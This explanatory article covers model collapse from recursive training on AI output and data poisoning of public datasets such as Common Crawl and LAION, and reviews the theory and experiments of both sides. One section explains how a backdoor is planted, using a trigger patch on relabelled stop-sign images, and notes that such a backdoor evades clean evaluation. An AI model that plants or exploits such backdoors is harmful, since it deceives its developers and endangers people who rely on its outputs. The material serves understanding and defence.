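# Model Collapse and Data Poisoning: The Integrity of Public Training Datasets

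## Public training data and the two ways it can be corrupted

Model collapse and data poisoning both involve corrupted training data, the examples from which a model learns its behaviour. Model collapse is the degradation of models over repeated rounds of training on the output of earlier models. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration or insertion of training data to change what a model learns. Both matter most for public datasets, meaning collections that anyone can download or that draw on the open web. Many developers use the same few collections, so a fault in one can affect many models.

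### What a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of them. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the parameters encode an approximation of the data's distribution, meaning what occurs in the data and how often.

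A generative model uses that distribution to produce new material of the same kind as its examples. For text, developers first cut documents into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "She poured the tea into the", a language model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.6 for "cup", 0.1 for "pot" and almost nothing for "violin". A program draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process to produce a passage. An image classifier takes a picture and returns only a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "stop", "give way" and "speed limit 50" for a camera in a car. Because a generative model's output looks like the rest of the web, it can end up in the next model's training data. With a classifier, the main worry is that someone has tampered with the pictures or the labels.

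Developers of large generative models train in stages. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed the technical papers behind well-known language models in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?* and found that most follow the same order. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of mostly web-scraped material, which gives it a general command of language. They then fine-tune it, usually on the company's own data, to teach particular behaviours, such as answering questions politely. Later they update it, reusing some of the old data and adding newly scraped pages. Most of the computing comes before fine-tuning. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models along with their data, reports in *Olmo 3* (2025) that developing the base model, the version that exists before fine-tuning, took over 90% of the project's computing effort.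 Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that fine-tuning sets are far smaller and therefore easier to influence.

Developers judge a model by its test loss, which is its average error on real data that it did not train on. A lower loss is better. For a language model, the error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.1 in another, the errors are 0.69 and 2.30, and the test loss over the two is 1.50. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 4.5, so the model does about as well as if it had narrowed the next token down to four or five equally likely candidates.

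Both measures are averages, so they hide performance on the tail, the rare cases in a distribution. The tail includes uncommon words and obscure subjects in text, and things like a stop sign half covered in snow in road images. If such signs make up one test image in a thousand, a classifier that misreads all of them loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

### The main public datasets and their keepers

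The largest source of text is Common Crawl, a US nonprofit with about 18 staff. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, and his family's foundation is still its main funder. Roughly once a month its crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them, adds some two billion pages to an archive that Amazon hosts and anyone may download for free. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study as finding that at least 64% of 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 trained on filtered versions of the archive. Common Crawl also says the archive supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3. Outsiders cannot update these figures. Vu and colleagues note that the papers for the major model families stopped giving specifics on training data after 2023, perhaps because of copyright lawsuits.

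Volunteers write and police Wikipedia, and the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers and publishes complete copies, known as dumps. In the *Olmo 3* training mix, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens, against 76.1% for Common Crawl. These shares probably understate Wikipedia's importance. Developers also use curated public sources as a reference for facts when they fine-tune and evaluate models, according to *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF.

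The best-known image datasets come from LAION, a German nonprofit research network. Its reference dataset, Re-LAION-5B, contains 5.5 billion image links, each paired with a caption, drawn from Common Crawl data up to September 2022. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that its datasets don't include the images themselves, so users must download them from the original sites. Whoever controls a site on the day of the download therefore determines what the user receives.

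The dataset's recent history shows the limits of LAION's own checks. LAION had filtered the earlier version, LAION-5B, for child sexual abuse material before release, but in December 2023 an outside researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in it to suspected material of this kind. LAION withdrew the dataset and compared it with some 16 million digital fingerprints of known images and links, most of them from child-protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links, or 0.000038% of the entries, and reissued the list eight months later. LAION (2024) conceded that current filters alone are not reliable enough to keep such material out of a web-scale collection.

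Among datasets for vehicles, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, assembled by researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, contains more than 50,000 photographs of signs in 43 classes. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago created KITTI, a set of recordings from a car fitted with cameras and a laser scanner, and the robotaxi company Waymo publishes the Waymo Open Dataset. These organizations recorded and labeled the scenes themselves. Such a dataset rarely changes after publication, and a person could look through much of it, which nobody can do with two billion web pages a month. It is most vulnerable to corruption in its labels and in the copies that others distribute. Carmakers also train on their own recordings, which they seldom release.

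### From web page to training set

Raw crawl data must be processed before it can be used for training. Turning web pages into a training set takes four main steps: collection, extraction, filtering and deduplication.

*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl's crawler collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts between 7 and 20 August, including 0.7 billion addresses it had never visited before. The crawler favours sites close to the heavily linked core of the web. Common Crawl does not alter a raw file after writing it, so the data is vulnerable during the visit, when the crawler records whatever the page shows.

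Extraction strips out the menus, advertisements and page code and keeps the readable text. Filtering then discards documents by rule. The Olmo 3 team began with 104 crawls and dropped pages that came from blocked addresses, were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too much repetition, contained stock spam phrases, or were not in English. In *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers almost 100 crawls, only about 40% of documents passed the test for English. Deduplication then removes copies. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on a large openly licensed collection, explains that heavy duplication harms a model's performance and makes it more likely to memorise passages. The numbers for Olmo 3 were as follows.

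| Point in the process | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Web pages collected by Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering by rule | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting passages that recur across pages | 9.7 billion |

The team then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality and drew the final mix from those bins. It contains 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of the starting number.

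With cuts that deep, the choice of filtering rules matters a great deal. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the customary filters to 39.1 billion documents and kept 12.7 billion, whereas a revised set of rules kept 34.2 billion. One customary rule, meant to catch garbled text, discards any page on which less than 80% of the characters are letters. It also discards mathematics, so a legitimate cleaning step removes part of the tail. Much of the difference was junk, though, since *CuraWeb*'s later quality check cut the 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

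The Olmo 3 process doesn't filter pages by who or what wrote them. The team included conversations with chatbots among the examples of good text used to train its quality-grading program, so fluent machine prose could well score higher than clumsy human prose. Cleaning also offers limited protection against sabotage. Hershkovitz argues that deduplication and similar steps can remove the irregularities that would have revealed tampering. The filters will still remove an attacker's page if it looks like spam, so the concern is malicious pages that read well.

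### Contamination, poisoning and doctored inputs

Contamination happens by accident. Someone publishes a travel article that a chatbot wrote, the crawler saves it, and a developer scrapes it to update a model. Each round in which a model trains and produces data that helps train the next model is called a generation. Even good articles can do harm in quantity and over repeated generations, because synthetic data (material that a model produced) tends to contain fewer rare items than human writing, and a model trained on a lot of it can lose those rare items, known as the tail. Most of the early research ignored the fact that the web carries the output of many companies' models, so a model also trains on its competitors' output. Experiments by Vu and colleagues suggest that this can supply concepts that a model's own data lacked, but can also make models more alike.

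Poisoning is deliberate. A poisoner may want to degrade a model generally, change its answer in one chosen case, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to 50 pictures of stop signs, labels them "speed limit 80", and inserts them into a public set of 50,000 pictures. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, is 0.1%. A classifier trained on the set still recognises ordinary stop signs, but it reads 90 out of 100 stop signs with the yellow square as "speed limit 80", an attack success rate of 90%. The square is the trigger, and the learned link between the square and the wrong label is the backdoor. Clean test pictures do not reveal the backdoor, so the model can pass its ordinary evaluation, as Hershkovitz stresses.

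Purpose distinguishes poisoning from contamination, whatever the tool. Ten thousand generated pages are contamination if a spammer published them to sell advertising, but poisoning if someone published them so that future models would learn a false claim.

An attacker can also leave the training data alone and alter the input to a finished model, which is usually called evasion. For example, tape on a real stop sign can make a classifier trained on clean pictures misread it. The OECD's summary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a widely used taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists evasion and poisoning as separate threats to predictive AI, which includes classifiers. The two attacks can look identical on the road, where a car fails to stop at a sign with a sticker on it, but poisoning corrupts the model during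 training. Retraining on clean data removes a backdoor but does little against evasion, which exploits weaknesses that ordinary training leaves behind. Protecting public datasets can therefore help against contamination and poisoning, but it does not solve evasion.

### Three disputed questions

In early experiments, models trained recursively on their own output lost the rare cases in the tail of the data distribution and eventually stopped producing meaningful content. Later work found that the damage stays bounded if developers keep the original human data and add synthetic data to it. The dispute is largely over which set-up resembles real practice. Vu and colleagues consider it impractical to discard all earlier data at each generation, and think that developers mix old and new data.

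It is unclear whether sabotaging models through their training data is practical. In the memorandum, Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but also says that attacks at the various training stages remain "largely theoretical" in deployed language models. Both statements can be true if planting bad data is easy but getting a useful effect out of a finished commercial model is hard. Evidence on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs, and on whether the effect survives filtering and fine-tuning, would help settle the question.

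States could protect public training data by listing it as critical infrastructure, as some governments do with other sectors or assets. Listing brings a lead agency, coordination and sometimes legal duties. Hershkovitz does not go that far, but wants governments to treat public datasets as part of the national security attack surface and to require provenance, a checkable record of where data came from and how it was changed, early in a dataset's creation. ITIF, which is concerned with privacy rather than sabotage, would have policymakers regulate harmful outputs and leave the use of public data for training largely open. The obvious candidates for any legal duty include small organizations, such as the operator of a web crawler, with about 18 staff, and the maintainers of a list of image links, with a core team of 21.

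## The case that training on AI output degrades models

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known version of this case. It distinguishes early from late model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tail of the data distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with far less variety. Other researchers define model collapse differently, and part of the later dispute stems from these differing definitions.

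Shumailov and colleagues argue that model collapse affects every kind of generative model that trains recursively on its predecessors' output, that indiscriminate use of such output causes irreversible defects, and that collapse happens even if each model learns almost perfectly. They conclude that developers who care about the tail of the distribution will always need access to data produced by people. They first presented the idea in a preprint, *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023). Its original version called the effect "model dementia", a name they dropped after readers objected that it trivialised the illness.

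### Three errors that compound

Shumailov and colleagues attribute the damage to three sources of error, mainly statistical approximation error. A model's output is a finite sample from its distribution, so it can miss things the distribution contains. This error disappears only as the sample size approaches infinity.

Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data. Suppose a developer fits a single bell curve to the heights of a group of adults and toddlers. The heights form two humps, but the curve will peak between them, at a height hardly anyone has, however many people the developer measures. Without other errors, this one happens only once, because every later model can copy the bell curve exactly.

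Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure. Even a flexible model with unlimited data can end up slightly wrong, because the algorithm that adjusts the parameters favours some solutions over others, and the developer's chosen measure of error has its own biases.

Each model learns its predecessor's mistakes and adds its own, and nothing in the loop corrects them. A more powerful model doesn't necessarily help, since it may approximate the true distribution better but may also reproduce the accumulated noise more faithfully.

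### How a rare word disappears

Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a model learns the word frequencies in its training text perfectly and generates 1,000 words at random according to those frequencies, and the next model trains only on those words. A word with a probability of 1/1,000 should appear once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%.

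If the word is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. If it appears twice, its probability doubles in the next model. The word's frequency therefore rises and falls by chance until it reaches zero. The probability that it has disappeared is about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten.

The text as a whole loses variety much more slowly. One way to measure variety is the chance that two words drawn at random from the model are different. If the model trained on a sample of *M* words, two draws have a 1/*M* chance of going back to the same word in the sample, in which case they match. Otherwise they go back to two separate words, which differ as often as two draws from the previous model would. Each generation therefore multiplies expected variety by (1 − 1/*M*). With 1,000 words per generation, variety takes almost 700 generations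 to halve. Population geneticists use the same arithmetic to describe how small, isolated populations lose genetic variants by chance.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that if a model is repeatedly trained on its own output, only one word is left after enough generations. They treat the process as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The text will eventually, by chance, consist of a single repeated word, and after that the model can only produce more of the same. The probability that a given word is the one left equals its share of the original text.

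Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that when each model is trained on the previous model's output, a word that occurred λ times in the original text has a probability of at least 1 − *e*^(−λ/*k*) of surviving *k* generations. A word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 generations, and one that occurred 1,000 times is almost certain to last that long. They also tested this on simple language models that predict each word from the few words before it, using Wikipedia text and a million generated tokens per generation. The share of the vocabulary that survived closely matched their formula.

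Suresh and colleagues take this as a sign that forgetting is slow, at least in simple models that learn nearly as well as possible. It is slow for common words, but people who worry about collapse mostly worry about the tail of the distribution, and roughly half of the distinct words in most large bodies of text occur only once.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Images and measurements vary continuously, so theorists often study the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, as the simplest stand-in. Its two parameters are the mean, which sets its centre, and the variance, which sets its width. One can start with a curve of mean 0 and variance 1, draw 100 numbers from it, and use their mean and variance to define the next curve. The next 100 numbers are drawn from that curve, and so on.

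The average of 100 numbers typically differs from the true mean by about 0.1, in either direction. The next generation starts from this wrong mean and adds its own error. Nothing moves the mean back towards 0, so it drifts at random, in steps proportional to the current width of the curve.

With 100 samples, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1 and is usually within about 14% of 1. Repeated multiplication by such factors shrinks the typical result. For example, a 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 98% of the starting value. The variance in a typical run therefore falls by about 1% per generation.

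| Generation | Standard deviation in a typical run | Variance averaged over many runs | Squared error averaged over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1 | 11.8 |

The squared error here is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the squared difference between the current and original means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. In the table, the typical curve narrows almost to a spike while the average variance stays constant and the average error keeps growing, because in a few rare runs the variance grows sharply instead of shrinking. Those runs keep the average variance from falling, and their means drift so far that they dominate the average error.

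Shumailov and colleagues prove that, for data with any number of dimensions, the expected squared error grows without limit and the variance falls to zero with probability 1. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Ott (2025) adds that the error in any single run almost surely settles at a finite value. As the curve narrows, its mean moves in smaller steps and converges. In the example with 100 samples, half of all runs end with a squared error below about 1.7.

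Ott concludes that a run like this does not collapse under one common definition, which requires the error to grow without limit. That seems too generous for anyone who has to use the model, because the typical run still ends with a model that produces nearly the same number every time. Only one run happens in the real world, so the typical outcome is also a better guide than an average dominated by rare runs.

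Ott also finds that the variance avoids collapse only if the number of samples grows faster than linearly from one generation to the next. Adding 100 samples in each generation is not enough, but increasing the number with the square of the generation is. Suresh and colleagues studied samples of fixed size and found that the number of generations until the standard deviation gets close to zero is roughly proportional to the sample size. In their 25 simulated runs with 100 samples each, the standard deviation always fell toward zero, while the means settled at different values. By the same rule, a million samples per generation would delay collapse for something like a million generations. If large models degrade within a few generations, sampling error in a simple distribution can't be the whole explanation.

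*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, addresses a disagreement over whether the wandering mean or the shrinking variance does more harm, and concludes that they contribute equally to the loss of information. In the example above, one generation of drift in the mean adds an average of 1/200 to the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and one generation of change in the variance adds 1/198. A model given the true variance would degrade only through drift in the mean, so having to estimate the variance roughly doubles the rate of degradation. The paper calls variance contraction a "silent killer" because the output can stay centred in the right place while its range narrows.

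The same paper proves that no estimation method can fundamentally beat this rate, so only outside intervention, such as adding real data, can stop the collapse. It also finds that the loop fails in the long run if developers let the real share of the mix decline towards nothing, and that for Gaussian data a constant share always does better than a declining one that uses the same total amount of real data.

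### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested several kinds of model. In the preprint, they repeatedly fitted a mixture of two bell curves to 1,000 samples from the previous fit. By generation 50 the fitted curves no longer matched the original data, and by generation 2,000 they had shrunk almost to a point. They also trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits. This kind of network compresses images into short codes and generates new images from such codes. After 20 generations without any original data, the model's images looked like a blend of all the digits.

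The experiment that drew the most attention used OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. Researchers fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. A perfect model would have reproduced the articles exactly.

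The next generation trained on the artificial dataset and produced another, and so on for nine generations. Each started again from a pretrained model, which limited how much the new data could change it. The team ran the sequence five times with different random seeds.

The team tried two settings. In the first, they kept none of the original text and trained each generation for five epochs, or passes through the data. Perplexity, roughly the number of next words a model is choosing between, rose from about 34 to between 54 and 62. In the second, they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation and trained for ten epochs. The degradation was minor, with perplexity staying between roughly 32 and 42. The settings also differ in training time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the original text, though that benefit looks large.

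Each model was prompted with a passage about who built the towers of English parish churches. The original fine-tuned model continued with a muddled but recognisable account of Revival architecture. Generation 1 wrote about St Peter's Basilica and placed one in Buenos Aires, and generation 5 produced a long list of languages. By generation 9, the model was listing jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

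Because the later models repeat themselves so much, the team checked whether repetition alone explained the damage. They applied a penalty of 2.0 for repeated phrases during generation. The models then picked less suitable continuations to avoid repetition, and the next generations did even worse, with perplexity doubling compared with the original.

The team also scored the generated text with the first model, which had been trained on real articles. Over the generations, more of the text became highly probable under that model, but a small and growing share was text it would hardly ever have produced. The later models had lost part of the tail of the real distribution, and their accumulated errors had created a false one.

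The experiment used OPT-125m, a tiny model by current standards, and covered fine-tuning, not pretraining. Shumailov and colleagues say they could easily repeat it with larger models trained from scratch, but decided against it because of the energy it would use. They also expected fine-tuning to understate the problem, and the preprint reports that fine-tuning showed only early signs of collapse.

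Another choice probably had the opposite effect. The team generated text with a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the best one at the end. This favours predictable text, so the search method itself removed much of the tail from each artificial dataset, in addition to what was lost through sampling error. That may explain why the damage appeared within nine generations, when the theory of sampling error predicts a much slower decline. The choice is still partly realistic. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that common settings for text generation, such as a low temperature (which makes the model favour likelier words), also remove rare events from the output and hence from the next training set.

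Evidence on larger models is beginning to appear. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) reports several rounds of continued pretraining of OLMo-2 models on their own output. Simple recursive training improved neither perplexity nor performance on downstream tasks at any model size. The paper interprets this as evidence that collapse is inherent in the procedure, and attributes other groups' successes to human-designed pipelines that bring in outside information. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence than the steep decline of OPT-125m, but it suggests that increasing model size alone does not solve the problem.

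### When only a little of the data is synthetic

Most of these experiments use generated text alone, whereas a web crawl contains a mixture of human and generated text. Developers normally expect a model's error to keep falling as they add training data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) find that if as little as 1% of the data is synthetic, the error eventually stops falling and adding more data no longer helps.

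A simple regression shows how synthetic data can bias a model. Suppose that an output rises by 1 for every unit of input in real data, but by only 0.8 in synthetic data from a flawed model. If 1% of the examples are synthetic, a model that fits the mixture perfectly will learn a slope of 0.998. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would let the model estimate that slope more precisely, but would not move it closer to 1. In this example, any synthetic share above zero biases the slope, and even at 0.1% the model learns 0.9998.

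The floor shrinks with the square of the synthetic share. At 1%, the squared error in the slope is four millionths, and at 0.1% it is a hundred times smaller. A developer would notice the floor only once the other errors had fallen to about the same level, so the problem is worst for the largest datasets, where developers count on further gains from scale. The argument also holds only if the synthetic data is wrong in a consistent direction, because more data would average out errors scattered evenly around the truth. Xie and Hu report that larger models tend to amplify collapse, which would make it harder for developers to escape the problem by building larger models.

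### Image models

Researchers found similar effects in image generators at about the same time. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared three loops in which each model trained on its predecessor's images alone, on those images plus a fixed set of real ones, or on those images plus fresh real ones at each generation. They concluded that without enough fresh real data, either the quality or the diversity of the images declines over the generations. They named the condition after mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

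Users tend to publish the pictures they like best, and many image generators have settings that reduce variety to improve quality. Training on images selected this way can keep quality high while diversity falls faster, so a viewer who looks at a few attractive pictures may miss the decline.

More recent work focuses on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) analysed a loop in which a fixed share α of each training set is fresh real data and the rest comes from the current model. They show that, when errors are small, the weight of an error made *m* generations ago is proportional to (1 − α)^(2*m*). After five generations, an error keeps about 35% of its weight if 10% of the data is fresh, and about 0.1% if half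 is fresh.

If every generation adds a new error of the same size, the total levels off at roughly five times the error of a single generation when 10% of the data is fresh, and at about 1.3 times when half of it is. The total never returns to zero as long as each generation keeps making errors. Khelifa and colleagues also ran the loop on an artificial ten-dimensional dataset. With 10% fresh data, the samples spread out over 20 generations instead of narrowing to a point, so degradation can take forms other than the shrinking bell curve.

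*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports eight generations of training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with between 10% and 90% fresh data. The models lost high-frequency content, meaning sharp edges and texture, and lost it fastest when little of the data was fresh. The paper attributes this to slight smoothing by each model, which accumulates over the generations.

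Theorists disagree about how quickly errors build up in general. In the bell-curve example, the average squared error grows roughly linearly. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, derive exponential growth unless developers include enough real data. A closed loop gets worse in both cases, but exponential growth leaves developers a far smaller margin for error.

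### Damage that average scores miss

*Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that when language models were trained recursively, their predictive entropy shrank well before their average scores on standard validation tests worsened. Predictive entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. A developer who watched only the validation scores would have noticed the damage late.

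Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, found something similar with pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. They trained image generators for six rounds on small pools that mixed real pictures with the previous model's output, and added random noise to some of the generated samples. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had blurred the real bags and caused pictures of other items to be classified as bags. The experiment shows that a count of examples per category can hide the loss of what makes the category recognisable, though the 57% figure is a poor guide to web-scale training because the pools were tiny and the noise was deliberate.

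In language models, the more worrying form of collapse is a loss of factual accuracy while the writing stays fluent. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, call this knowledge collapse and divide it into three stages. In stage A the model answers accurately. In stage B it still follows the format of the task and sounds confident, but more of its answers are false. In stage C its answers become incoherent and its accuracy approaches chance.

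They tested this on Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters. Each generation received a light round of fine-tuning on 8,000 short passages, of which 25%, 50% or 100% were synthetic. The team then asked the model 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography, world religions and US history. With 25% synthetic data, the model entered stage B only in later generations. With 50%, it left stage A around the middle of the run. With 100%, it passed through stage B early and reached stage C.

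One question, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés, was why the Spanish had gone to the Americas. Before the loop began, the model correctly answered that they wanted to expand Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. By generation 6 of the 25% run, it answered instead that they were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936. The same wrong answer appeared by generation 4 of the 50% run. By generation 4 of the 100% run, the model was writing fragments about "a brutal and brutal spectacle", with very little confidence.

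The prompt format also affected how soon the model's answers broke down. In US history, with half the data synthetic, they broke down by generation 6 if the prompt included worked examples, but not until generation 8 if it asked for a short answer. Keisha and colleagues suggest that the examples give a degrading model more surface patterns to imitate. When the team trained on passages about world religions and tested on the same subject, accuracy fell by about 0.0005 per generation, compared with 0.008 for general passages.

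The study covers one small model and five subjects. In its example answers, the 100% run is already wrong at generation 0, before any recursive training, although all three runs should have started from the same model. The overall pattern doesn't depend on that one question, but the 100% column isn't a clean before-and-after comparison.

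## The case that degradation is avoidable

Researchers who think the alarm is overblown mostly accept the experimental results but dispute the set-ups. They argue that the worst results come from training loops that discard all earlier data at every generation, which real developers do not do, and that people use the term "model collapse" for outcomes of very different severity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues make this argument most fully in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025).

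### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. Many papers gave no explicit definition, and some used more than one. Three definitions concern test loss, and one concerns how quickly a model improves as developers add data. The other four concern the model's output, such as its variety or the tail of its distribution.

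An example from linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy measurements, shows how much depends on whether a developer keeps the old data. The developer uses each model to predict new outputs and adds random noise to imitate real measurements. They then train the next model either on this new data alone or on all the data accumulated so far.

| Model collapse means that... | Data accumulate | Data replaced |
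|---|---|---|
| test loss rises catastrophically | No | Yes |
| test loss rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | Yes | Yes |
| test loss grows without limit over the generations | No | Yes |
| the variety of the output shrinks towards zero | No | No |
| extra data improves the model at a different rate than real data would | Yes | Yes |
| distinct groups in the real data vanish or blur together | No | No |
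| the tail of the real data disappears | No | No |
| the model produces things that the real data would never contain | No | No |

A developer who keeps the earlier data therefore has a collapsed model under two of the eight definitions. The "no" entries for variety and the tail are weak evidence. The example fixes the inputs and the amount of noise in advance, so the model learns only the line and has no tail to lose.

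Researchers have also disagreed about how to interpret one real experiment. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on a fixed set of real faces plus a growing number of synthetic ones. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse because quality had fallen. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) took the same curve as evidence that developers can avoid collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

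Schaeffer and colleagues think leading companies train each new model with more computing power and more data. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. In their account, filtering also improves, and synthetic text is added to the older text on the web without replacing it, so the human share of the total falls. They therefore consider it unrealistic to assume that all earlier data is deleted after each generation. The results of Shumailov and colleagues fit this view, since their language model degraded only slightly when they mixed 10% of the original text into each generation.

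Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that total collapse would take too long to matter. If a perfect learner keeps resampling its own output, the expected number of generations until only one word is left is proportional to the number of words per generation times the entropy of the original text, a measure of its variety. They estimate that humanity, with around a quadrillion tokens of public text available, could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. This estimate covers only the final stage of collapse and only sampling error, which acts too slowly to explain the damage in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment.

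### Why keeping the old data limits the error

The mathematics is easiest to follow when a developer estimates a single number, such as an average, from a batch of real measurements. This estimate is the first model, and it has a random error with variance *v*. The developer uses it to generate a synthetic batch of the same size, whose values centre on the estimate, and then trains the next model.

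If the developer replaces the data, each model equals its predecessor plus a new random error with variance *v*. The variances of independent errors add up, so the expected squared error of the *n*th model is *nv*.

If the developer replaces the data but trains the *n*th model on *n* synthetic batches from its predecessor, averaging reduces the variance of the new error to *v*/*n*. The total variance is then *v*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*), which grows slowly but has no upper limit.

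If data accumulate, the *n*th model averages all *n* batches. The average of the first *n* − 1 batches is the previous model's estimate, and the newest batch is centred on that estimate. The new model therefore equals the old one plus the newest batch's error divided by *n*, which adds a variance of *v*/*n*². The total is *v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/*n*²), which stays below *v* × π²/6, or about 1.64*v*.

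Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the corresponding results for accumulation in linear regression, building on Dohmatob and colleagues' earlier proof for replacement. With *d* inputs, *T* measurements per batch and noise of variance σ², the first model's error is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1), and the same sums multiply it to give the later models' errors. The models compare as follows, in units of the first model's error.

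| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Upper limit | None | None | 1.64 |

The error here excludes noise that no model could predict. If that noise has a variance of 1 and the developer has 10 inputs and 111 measurements, the first model's error above the noise is 0.1, so its total squared error is 1.1. With accumulation the total never rises above about 1.16, while with replacement it reaches 2.0 by the tenth generation.

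The developer adds no real data after the first batch, so the share of real data falls towards zero, but the error stays bounded. Later synthetic batches add little information, but each is a smaller share of the total than the last and can do less damage.

The result assumes that errors scatter evenly around the previous model. If every synthetic batch were also off by a fixed amount *b* in the same direction, accumulation would shift the estimate by a further *b*/*n* at generation *n*, and the total shift would grow slowly but without limit. By generation 10 it would be about 1.9*b*, compared with 9*b* under replacement.

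### Tests on text, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the idea on language models with between 9 million and about 125 million parameters. They trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories, and used it to write a new collection of the same size. They then trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far.

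The smallest model started with a test loss of 1.82, a perplexity of about 6. Under replacement, the loss rose to 2.39 by generation 4 and 2.91 by generation 10, a perplexity of about 18. When the team replaced the data with larger and larger synthetic sets, the loss at generation 4 was 2.18. When data accumulated, it was 1.74, slightly better than at the start. The largest model's loss rose from 1.71 to 2.23 under replacement and fell to 1.59 under accumulation.

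They also generated stories at a low temperature of 0.3, which removes some of the less likely text. When the new stories replaced the old data, the smallest model's loss rose to 9.85 by generation 10. When they were added to the old data instead, the loss was 1.75 at generation 4, almost the same as at the normal temperature. This suggests keeping the old data also protects against fairly severe distortion in the new data, at least for a few generations.

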